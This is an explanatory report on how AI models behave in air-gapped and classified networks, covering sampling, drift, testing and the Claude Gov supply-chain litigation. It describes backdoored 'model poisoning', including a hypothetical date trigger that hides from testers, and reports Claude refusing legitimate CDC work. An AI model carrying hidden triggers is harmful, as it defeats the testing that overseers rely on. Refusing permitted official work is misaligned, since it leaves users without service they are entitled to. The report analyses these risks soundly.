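# Predictable behaviour of AI models inside air-gapped and classified networks

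## What a restricted network is and what predictable behaviour means

Armies, intelligence agencies, hospitals and other organisations with confidential data run AI models on restricted networks. A restricted network is separated from the public internet, either because nothing physically connects the two or because all traffic has to pass through controlled gateways. An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside system, so data and software enter it only by a controlled transfer, for instance on a disk that an authorised person carries in. Most of these models are large language models, which continue a text one small piece at a time and can therefore answer questions, summarise documents and write code.

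A developer normally runs its model on its own servers, monitors how it performs and installs a new version when something goes wrong. On a restricted network, the developer often cannot do any of this. People who rely on the model there have to predict its behaviour from tests that were usually run elsewhere, so they need to know how far the results apply to the installed copy.

### Where the model runs

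Some customers install the model on their own machines. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital that did so with an open-weights model, one whose developer publishes the files for others to run. The installation is restricted because a firewall blocks traffic from the model to the public internet, but it is not air-gapped because a narrow, fixed opening still carries logins and program requests.

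A classified cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial provider builds and runs for government secrets. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers several, and describes its Secret Region as "an air-gapped cloud", meaning that it is not connected to the internet. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced that customers of its Top Secret cloud could use a model from the developer Anthropic without managing any infrastructure. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025) quotes the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, on the intelligence agencies' use of a new chatbot in secret and top secret clouds, so such use is already routine.

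In the field, the model may have to run on whatever device a soldier carries. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper by EdgeRunner AI, describes a military language model that runs on the user's device and looks up documents stored there. The company reports that the model matches a leading cloud model on military tasks, though it wrote the test sets for those tasks itself.

These settings differ in how easily the system can change without the customer noticing. In a cloud region, the provider's staff maintain the machines and software that run the model, and the customer may never see them do it. On the customer's own machines, the customer's administrators make the changes. A device in the field may go unchanged for months, but a unit can then end up with two devices running different versions.

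The US Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sorts information in cloud services into four impact levels. Level 2 covers unclassified information that is not controlled, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. Level 6 information may be kept only in government clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks. The guide does not cover missions above Secret.

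### How the model gets in

Before a model can run on a restricted network, someone has to package it. The package mainly consists of the weights, the numbers that training fixed and that determine what the model computes. At two bytes each, 20 billion weights take up 40 gigabytes. The package also has to include everything the software would normally download (drivers, libraries, the model's vocabulary file), because these can't be downloaded from inside the network. If the customer has built an application around a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a different model has to take its place. *Porting an LLM based Application from ChatGPT to an On-Premise Environment* (2025) describes such a move and warns that it can be laborious in a way that moving ordinary software is not.

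The package then crosses the boundary, on physical media or through a gateway, and undergoes a security review. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate for this step. The gate verifies digital signatures and records of origin where they exist, refuses unsafe ways of loading a file, scans the packages, then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the decision. Such a check can catch tampering, but it does little to establish whether the model summarises a report correctly. The US defence policy act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a common security framework for the AI it acquires, including model weights, as Ferraro explains in *CMMC For AI?* (2026).

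On a US government network, the decisive step is the *authorization to operate*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a senior federal official's official decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. The authorization does not guarantee that the system will behave in a particular way.

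The decision is also narrower than vendors tend to assume. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that the official judges people, procedures and technology together, for one mission. The same software needs a new authorization when another unit wants to use it for another mission. A system that holds compartmented intelligence also needs an authorization from the intelligence community. Cloud providers can obtain a provisional authorization, which confirms that their service meets the Defense Department's rules for a given Impact Level, but a unit that builds on the service must still get its own authorization.

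Carroll looked for benchmark data on how long approval takes and found none. The closest available evidence is one security firm's internal survey of 20 projects, with timelines of up to 36 months. The Army wants to shorten the wait with Project Gatekeeper, which went live in October 2026. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that leading AI models will soon help with the project's security testing. Delay also affects predictability, because a model approved after two years enters use with test results that are two years old.

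The last step is installation, on machines and with settings that the model's developer may never have seen. DISA tells system owners to test the security settings it prescribes in a representative local environment first, and admits that nobody can test them against every possible software configuration. A test environment may need its own authorization, as does the unclassified replica for developing and testing updates in Carroll's hypothetical programme.

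### From weights to words

Once the model is in place, a user sends it a prompt. The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

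Suppose the model is summarising an intelligence report and has written "An attack is". To keep the numbers small, let the vocabulary hold only three candidates: "possible" with a logit of 2, "likely" with 1 and "certain" with 0. The probability of a token with logit z is

p = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all candidates)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses.

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
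|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| likely | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| certain | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. At temperature 1, about one run in eleven produces "An attack is certain" from the same weights and report. The lower the temperature, the rarer this answer becomes. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding. In theory it gives one answer per prompt, but in practice tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic can change which token is chosen when the top logits are nearly equal.

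The small chance of sampling a less probable token also adds up over a longer text. If the top token has a probability of 98% at every step, a sampled sentence of 50 tokens consists entirely of top tokens in only 36% of runs.

### What can change while the weights stay fixed

The temperature is one part of the serving stack, which is everything that turns the model's weights into answers. Any part of it can change without anyone retraining the model.

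| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Carries out the arithmetic | A newer type of processor |
| Inference software | Loads the weights and schedules requests | An update to a library |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits represent each number | 8-bit arithmetic in place of 16-bit |
| Sampling settings | Govern the choice of each token | Temperature 0.7 in place of 0 |
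| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's text | A new sentence about format |
| Filters | Block or flag prompts and answers | A longer list of forbidden subjects |
| Tools | Let the model search documents or run programs | New files in the search index |

Lowering a model's numerical precision may or may not change its weights. An operator can run the model with coarser arithmetic without changing the stored weights. But engineers often fit a model onto a small device by rounding the stored weights, which is called quantization. Strictly, this produces a new set of weights, even if the product keeps its old name.

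The other parts change routinely. AWS launched its model service in the Top Secret cloud with filters, but planned document search and agents (programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools) for later releases. An evaluation done at launch would therefore cover a system with fewer tools than users were due to get later.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), a taxonomy of fifteen ways such systems go wrong, draws on earlier studies to argue that changing inference settings can break previously stable behaviour. It also describes how accuracy drops without setting off an alarm when operators economise by truncating long inputs or routing requests to a weaker model.

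### Three strengths of predictability

"It behaves as it did when tested" can mean at least three things.

In the strictest sense, predictable behaviour means that the same prompt, under the same settings, always returns exactly the same text. This is easy to check, since a single mismatch disproves it. But testing covers only the prompts someone has tried, and Vinay notes that small changes in phrasing or order can markedly alter a model's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same.

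Under a looser definition, a model is predictable if the distribution of its outputs is stable. Individual answers may vary, but over many runs the share of summaries containing "likely", their average length and the model's refusal rate stay the same. Checking this takes repeated runs and some statistics.

Predictable behaviour can also mean that a model meets a stated requirement. Someone specifies in advance what counts as an acceptable answer and how often the model may fail to give one. The answers may vary as long as they fit that description.

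A model that summarises intelligence reports might receive one that reads, "A single source of unknown reliability claims that the brigade will move on Friday." Every summary must keep the warning about the source.

- With greedy decoding, the model writes "The brigade will move on Friday" every time. The output is identical and its distribution is perfectly stable, and every summary violates the requirement.
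- With sampling, the model words each summary differently but always keeps the warning. It fails the test of identical output and meets the requirement.
- Over thousands of runs, the model drops the warning in 2% of summaries, both during testing and a year later. The distribution is stable. The requirement as written fails, but a requirement that tolerated 5% would hold.
- After an update the summaries become twice as long and still keep the warning. The distribution has shifted, and the requirement holds.

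Identical output on a set of prompts implies a stable distribution on those prompts, but neither implies conformity. Identical output does allow test results to carry over from one place to another. If the model passed on a thousand prompts in the laboratory and the installed copy returns the same thousand texts, the copy also passes on those prompts. Any errors the model made in laboratory tests carry over in the same way.

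Conformity matters most to most users, and it is the hardest to establish because a test can cover only a sample of cases. If a model meets the requirement in all of 299 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time (0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05). This assumes that the test reports resemble those analysts will later give the model.

### Three sources of changed answers

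That assumption weakens with time, which is why it helps to keep three causes of changed answers apart.

Version drift is a change in behaviour that happens because somebody replaced the model or altered its serving stack. On a restricted network it should come in steps, since somebody has to bring each change in or make it on site. Data drift happens when the inputs or the world change and an unchanged model does worse as a result. For example, reports may start to come from a different region, headquarters may adopt a new template, or a code name may appear that did not exist when training ended. An air gap does not protect against data drift. Nondeterminism means that the same model can give different outputs for the same prompt and settings, even in two runs a minute apart.

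People in the field do not always keep to these distinctions. In March 2026 a Pentagon memorandum warned of "drift" in Claude, Anthropic's model, which could "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. Here, that would be called version drift, because new data changes a model's weights only if someone retrains it and installs the result. A case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California involved Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security users. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes deployed models as static, based on evidence that the government did not rebut, but data drift can still affect a static model.

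An operator who has kept old prompts and their answers can usually tell the causes apart. Running the prompts ten times in one afternoon, with nothing else changed, measures the nondeterminism. If the answers differ from the recorded ones by clearly more than that, the likely cause is a change in the weights or the serving stack. If the answers to the old prompts have not shifted but analysts complain about the summaries of this month's reports, data drift is the most likely cause. Both the old and new answers need to come from repeated runs. Vinay cites reports of outputs that diverged by more than 20 to 30% between runs on multi-step reasoning tasks, and with that much noise a single rerun can neither reveal version drift nor rule it out.

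## Claude Gov and the dispute over whether a delivered model can change

In 2026 two federal courts considered how much power Anthropic keeps over Claude Gov once the model is running on a restricted network belonging to the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Department said it feared that Claude would behave differently during an operation than it had in testing. One court ruled for Anthropic in August, and the other ruled for the Department in September.

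### How a contract dispute became a security question

The Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

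Anthropic's reasons for limiting Claude's use were partly about predictability. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He wrote in January 2026 that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how "these particular models behave". Two months later, the Department cited doubts about Claude as a reason to remove it.

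On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, at about the time its rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth said the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal label for a supplier whose products could compromise government systems. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and the Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

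### Under Secretary Michael's memorandum

The Department's technical case rested on a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract with Amodei at the same time. According to the California court, it was the only analysis behind the designation. Michael raised four technical concerns:

- **Alteration during operations.** Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it believed that the Department had crossed one of its red lines.
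- **Drift.** Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, which is version drift in the terms used earlier.
- **Hidden biases.** The model could lean in directions that the Department had not noticed.
- **Backdoors.** The model could contain hidden openings for a hostile party.

Michael did not explain which of two meanings of "backdoor" he had in mind. In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a secret way into a running system, and an outsider needs a connection to use it. In a language model, it usually means a trained behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. This behaviour is delivered inside the weights, so it works even on a machine with no connection.

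The same distinction applies to the rest of the list. Altering a model during an operation requires access to it, and drift of the kind Michael described requires a new version, so an air gap protects against both. It does not protect against a hidden bias, which requires nothing further from the developer after delivery.

Much of the memorandum concerned trust. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms, argued its case in the press and wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them for an exception to a red line. Such a call would give the company a say in what the contract permitted, but no way to change the model.

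Michael also objected that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. The objection concerned a remark that an Anthropic executive had made to one of the Department's software vendors. Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to this use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to press articles that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court.

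### Anthropic's evidence that deployed models are static

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said that Anthropic delivers the model to the Department or its main contractor and has no further part in running it. They also said that once the model is in place, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts.

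They also described the model as static, meaning that it cannot degrade or change on its own. This fits how language models work. The software reads the weights to compute each token but does not change them. A long conversation affects the answers because the earlier text is part of the input, but the weights stay the same.

The declarations also distinguished Claude from conventional software, which a vendor can patch by rewriting a few lines and leaving the rest alone. Anthropic says it cannot update a Claude model this way and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. This protects the customer from small, unnoticed changes, but it also makes each replacement a bigger change, because training can shift behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to affect. The customer can therefore infer little from the old model's test results about whether the new model will pass.

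The Department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into operational use. According to the California court, they conduct security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real applications, then compare its answers with those of baseline models and humans. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, but it responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

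These claims come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, and no independent laboratory examined them for the court. But the government was well placed to contradict them, since its own staff and contractors run the systems, and it offered no evidence against them. It had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any. That makes the evidence on access fairly strong. The evidence on testing is weaker, because it shows that the Department tests the models but not how many faults the tests miss.

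### From remote control to "model poisoning"

The government changed its argument during the lawsuit. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he omitted this claim and discussed only the risk of model updates. By the summary judgment stage, when each side asked for a decision on the written evidence, the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". They now warned of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a new version before delivering it.

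The California court counted this shift as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. That is a reasonable legal inference, since the first explanation had failed and the second appeared to take its place. But the second explanation is a much better technical argument. Even if everything Anthropic said about access is true, a new model could still arrive with a tendency that the customer does not want. Anthropic chooses the training data and the behaviour that training rewards, and the customer receives billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of instructions.

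### The CDC incident

The government's main example of Claude refusing official work came from outside the military. In 2025 Anthropic's general commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The California court found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the outcome.

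The incident concerned a different product from the one on the Department's networks. The commercial version has three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model responds, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard only records risk scores and cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

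The order does not identify which layer caused the CDC's refusals, although this matters for the argument about training. If a real-time safeguard in the serving stack stopped the prompts, someone could have removed it without changing the weights. If the model itself had learned to decline certain subjects, the customer would have needed new system prompt instructions or a different model.

So the incident is weak evidence that Claude Gov would refuse a military task. It is better evidence of a more general problem, which is that a model prepared for the public, with no hostile intent, can fail a government user whose work resembles something the developer wanted to prevent. For example, questions about dangerous pathogens may look alike whether they come from a public health laboratory or from someone planning an attack. Testing the model with the agency's own prompts would probably have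 exposed the refusals before anyone depended on it.

### The California order

Judge Rita Lin decided the first case on 27 August. Section 3252, the statute at issue, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that the statute was aimed at covert acts and hacks and did not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

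The government conceded most of the technical points. According to the California court, it accepted that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose behaviour users cannot explain by inspecting its inner workings. It did not dispute that the Department decides when to install a future version, and it offered no evidence that existing tests would miss a vulnerability. Judge Lin observed that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed from the others because it had asked questions and publicly criticised the Department's terms.

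The concession only compares Claude with its competitors, so it does not show whether any of them is safe. It left the Department without a technical reason for singling out Anthropic, but it did not settle whether anyone can adequately test a black box model for military use.

Judge Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She pointed to conduct that fits badly with a fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. The order left the Department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

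### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The Department had issued two designation letters under two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The second letter relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged it directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so that court was not reviewing Judge Lin's decision. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, but did not decide who was right.

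At the May hearing in Washington, two of the three judges focused on the model's predictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government's concession on this point had helped Anthropic in California, because a property that all models share could not justify excluding one supplier, but the two Washington judges treated unpredictability as a reason for caution.

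Katsas and Rao ruled for the Department on 25 September. The 2018 Act applies to "any person", whether or not that person is an adversary. It covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, neither Anthropic's motive nor its openness matters. RedState reports that Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty" while accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

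The majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model, its ability in theory to supply updates, and its past refusals, even though Anthropic had later resolved them. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could access a deployed system. The government had given up that claim, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

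This appears to conflict with the California findings, in which Judge Lin accepted that the usage policy for the Department was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Both statements can be true if they refer to different times. Anthropic can train a model before delivery to resist uses that the terms forbid, but after delivery it can only complain or sue when the Department breaks those terms. The CDC's experience with the commercial model does not show whether Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to resist such uses.

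Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the 2018 Act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk quotes her warning that a contractor in Anthropic's position must accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that she argued Anthropic did meet the Act's definition, but her own words show that she argued the opposite.

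Her objection is stronger because the majority's reasoning is so broad. Anthropic's competitors also train their models to decline some requests, so under this definition they manipulate their products too. The only difference between an acceptable supplier and an excluded one would be the Secretary's judgment that the risk is serious enough. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for contractors. The majority answers that courts should not second-guess the Department about how much uncertainty to accept in a system it takes to war.

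The California ruling did not cancel the second designation, so the Department may still exclude Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

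### What static weights guarantee and what they leave open

Neither court found that a delivered Claude model changes by itself, and the government in the end did not argue that it does. This matters to the operator of a restricted network because static weights rule out gradual decay and learning from users. If the model's behaviour has changed, the operator can look for the cause in the serving stack, the inputs or a replaced file. Anthropic's evidence about access covered only the company's own access. It did not establish that cloud staff, contractors and administrators leave the rest of the system unchanged.

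A fixed model can still behave very differently from one input to the next. Suppose someone trained a model to drop warnings about unreliable sources whenever a report is dated 2027. Testers who use reports from 2026 find nothing wrong with the summaries. On 1 January 2027, the warnings start to disappear from summaries of new reports, although the model's weights have not changed. If the operator reruns the old prompts, the old answers come back, so the check described earlier would point to data drift. To the analysts, it would look as if someone had tampered with the model overnight.

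Nothing in the California record suggests that Claude Gov contains such behaviour. The example is relevant because such behaviour would be consistent with every statement Anthropic made about static models. A disconnected model has no clock, but it can respond to a date, a place name or a type of request in the text it receives.

Testing helps most with faults that occur often. The 299 clean trials that put a failure rate below 1% are far too few to rule out a rarer fault. If a fault affects one prompt in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent tests will all miss it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 3,000 tests. No number of tests will find a fault whose trigger never occurs in the test material. Testing with prompts based on the Department's real missions, as Anthropic's evidence described, is a sensible defence against broad refusals like the CDC's, but it offers much less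 protection against someone who knows what the testers are likely to ask.

### Why influence through training is a different risk

Remote control and training could both lead to a refusal in the middle of an operation, so Michael's memorandum could treat them as one danger. But they would require different things of Anthropic, and different defences work against them.

| Form of influence | When Anthropic would have to act | What it could know by then | The Department's defence |
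|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control of the running model | During the operation | What the operation is and how it is going | No connection to Anthropic |
| Behaviour trained into the installed version | Before delivery | Only what it can guess about later uses | Tests before approval |
| Behaviour trained into a later version | Before the next delivery | Whatever it has learned since, including from a dispute with the customer | Tests, and the option of keeping the old version |

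A developer with remote control of a model could wait for one particular operation and interfere only with that. A developer working through training has to commit months earlier, without knowing what the operation will be. Testers will probably notice a broad reluctance trained into the model, and a trigger narrow enough that they will probably miss it may never come up in use. Deliberate sabotage is therefore harder to target through training than through remote control. A model can also refuse by accident, which has the same effect on a commander waiting for an answer.

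The government's best argument therefore holds even without a secret plot. Anthropic had openly named two things it did not want Claude to do, and it controls the model's training. The effects of training do not follow the wording of a contract, so a model that learns to avoid lethal autonomous warfare might also hesitate over a lawful request to rank targets for a human officer. The CDC's experience shows that this worry is more than theoretical. The Department could not rule the problem out by inspecting the weights, and even a thorough test leaves some uncertainty in a system where one failure may kill people. On this view, the Department may reasonably prefer a supplier whose aims for the model match its own.

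Anthropic's best reply is that the argument is a reason to test every developer's model, not just Anthropic's. Every developer shapes its model through training, and a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" on paper may still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests. The contract binds the people who use Claude but does not change the model's weights. The Department tests each version on its own kinds of tasks, decides whether to install it, and can stop buying. Anthropic had also disclosed its limits in advance, which gave the testers a good idea of where to look. Before March 2026, the Department had worked under these limits without identifying any supply chain risk from Anthropic.

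The evidence clearly favours Anthropic's position that it could not change a Claude model it had already delivered. The government reasonably argues that the Department could not be sure how that model would behave, though this concern applies to all its suppliers. The Department could give Claude Gov and competing models the same set of lawful military tasks and count the refusals, which would help more than either side's account of the other's motives. Judge Lin's order contains no such figures.

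Later versions are the hardest part of the problem for Anthropic's side. The government accepted in California that the Department can decline a new model. But the old version lacks information about events after its training unless someone supplies it in the input, and its abilities fall behind those of newer models, so the Department will eventually want a replacement. The new model replaces the old one entirely, so the earlier test results do not carry over. Keeping the old version in service until the new one has completed the same tests would let the Department see which answers have changed.

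## Who can change a system after installation

Anthropic says it hands over Claude Gov and the customer decides whether to install anything newer. But two other companies, AWS and the data analysis firm Palantir, ran the platforms that hosted Claude, Fortune (2026) reports. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google each divide control with the customer differently. Controlling the weights does not give a party control of the rest of the serving stack, so control of each part has to be traced separately.

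### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports the company's claim that no major language model had run fully apart from the internet before. The project took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Only the US government can reach the network, and about 10,000 people could in theory use the model.

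William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said the model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. He said this was for secrecy, because a model that learned from analysts' questions might later reveal them to somebody else.

But "static" here describes only what users can do to the model. Staff who run the cloud could still load a newer model or edit the system prompt. Manson's article does not cover how a replacement model would reach the network or whether the agencies could decline one.

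The service went live before the intelligence community had tested and accredited it. One advantage of this order is that the agencies could test the copy they were going to use, on the machines where it would run. The drawback is that, according to Chappell, the system was already answering questions.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. A day later, it published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which includes some of the contract's wording. The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

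The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI will not put them on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone or a soldier's computer, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on such a device. OpenAI does not name the cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* repeated the New York Times's observation that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

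OpenAI also operates the filters. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of protections around the model, and that it will be "running and updating classifiers" to check that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier is a program that sorts prompts or answers into categories, such as permitted and forbidden. OpenAI does not explain whether these classifiers block an answer or only report it. Updating them can change what users receive only if they block, in which case a prompt that used to get an answer may suddenly be refused.

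OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government on site, and cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". Their work includes helping to "improve systems over time", so OpenAI expects the system to change. OpenAI does not say whether they can alter the installed system themselves or see users' prompts, or who approves their work.

By OpenAI's account, the Department accepted a supplier with more continuing control than Anthropic had. Yet the Department had cited interference during an operation as a reason to exclude Anthropic, even though Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard could not block an answer. The Department may have thought OpenAI less likely to use its control against the Department, because OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not. The unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may also give the Department a veto over updates.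 But from the technical arrangements alone, an outsider would expect OpenAI to be able to change its system more easily than Anthropic could change Claude Gov.

A clause in the published wording repeats a Pentagon directive's requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous verification, validation and testing in realistic environments "before deployment". These tests cover the classifiers in place at the time. OpenAI may update the classifiers afterwards, and the published wording does not require new tests when it does.

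### Gemini on the customer's own site

Google sells a version of its cloud that runs on machines in the customer's building, with no connection to Google. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini models became generally available on it in August 2025. This was unusual at the time, since TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic did not let their latest models run on customers' premises. According to Google's Shirodkar (2025), the air-gapped product is authorized for Secret and Top Secret work, and customers can connect the models to their own data.

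Google publishes the technical documentation, so it is possible to follow an update from start to finish.

1. Google releases a new version of the whole platform.
2. Someone downloads it on a machine with internet access and copies it to a portable drive.
3. Someone carries the drive across the air gap and uploads the files to machines on the site.
4. The operator computes a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, and compares it with the expected one. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists this among the requirements.
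5. An administrator sets a maintenance window. Google Cloud's *Overview of Upgrade API* describes two per organisation, one for small patches and one for minor versions, which are larger.
6. An operator starts the upgrade with a command.

No one at Google can carry out these steps from outside, but the people who carry them out inside are not necessarily the customer's own staff. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* distinguishes infrastructure operators, who look after the platform, from platform administrators, who manage an organisation's use of it, and application operators, who build and run programs on it. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the infrastructure operator may be Google itself or a partner, so some customers will have the vendor's staff inside the air gap.

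The customer can postpone an update but is not supposed to refuse it. Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* gives infrastructure operators 60 days to install a minor version, and 120 at the latest, unless Google directs otherwise. They may skip to the newest patch but must install every minor version in order. Google supports each minor version for one year from its release, so a customer that installs one on day 120 has about eight months of support left.

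An air gap makes these deadlines hard to enforce. If a customer ignores them, the installed system keeps running, but the customer loses support, including security patches. Google promises a year's notice of any change that stops existing programs from working. It also reserves the right to ask customers to move to a newer version if it cannot fix a critical security hole in the old one. The policy does not give customers the right to return to an earlier version after an upgrade.

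It is harder to find out what an update does to the model. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026) cover networking, storage, virtual machines and monitoring, but contain nothing about Gemini's answers. They list errors that can occur during upgrades from certain versions, and a fix for a component for managing graphics processors that had failed to load during the previous upgrade. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, the public list for the air-gapped platform, includes two embedding models but no version of Gemini.

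An update that replaced the embedding model could also change Gemini's answers, even if Gemini and the document collection stayed the same. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search tool uses those numbers to find documents related to a question. With a different embedding model, the search could retrieve different documents for Gemini.

A model with the right name may still run under different limits. Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* gives a maximum input of 32,000 tokens on the air-gapped platform, or roughly 24,000 English words. If an agency had tested a Gemini model on Google's public cloud with 60,000-word case files, the results would not apply to the installed system, which cannot take in such a file whole.

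Google's connected version also runs on the customer's premises, but it must continuously send Google proof over the internet that nobody has tampered with the software. According to Google Cloud, if this signal stops for more than 30 minutes in a row, the machines running Gemini shut down until it returns. This is meant to protect the system's integrity, but it also means that a broken cable can take the model out of service. Both versions are called Google Distributed Cloud, so a customer that worries about losing the model during an operation needs to know which one it is buying.

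### Control of each part

The table compares the three deployments. "Not public" means the company's announcements or documentation do not specify the answer, though the contract may well do so.

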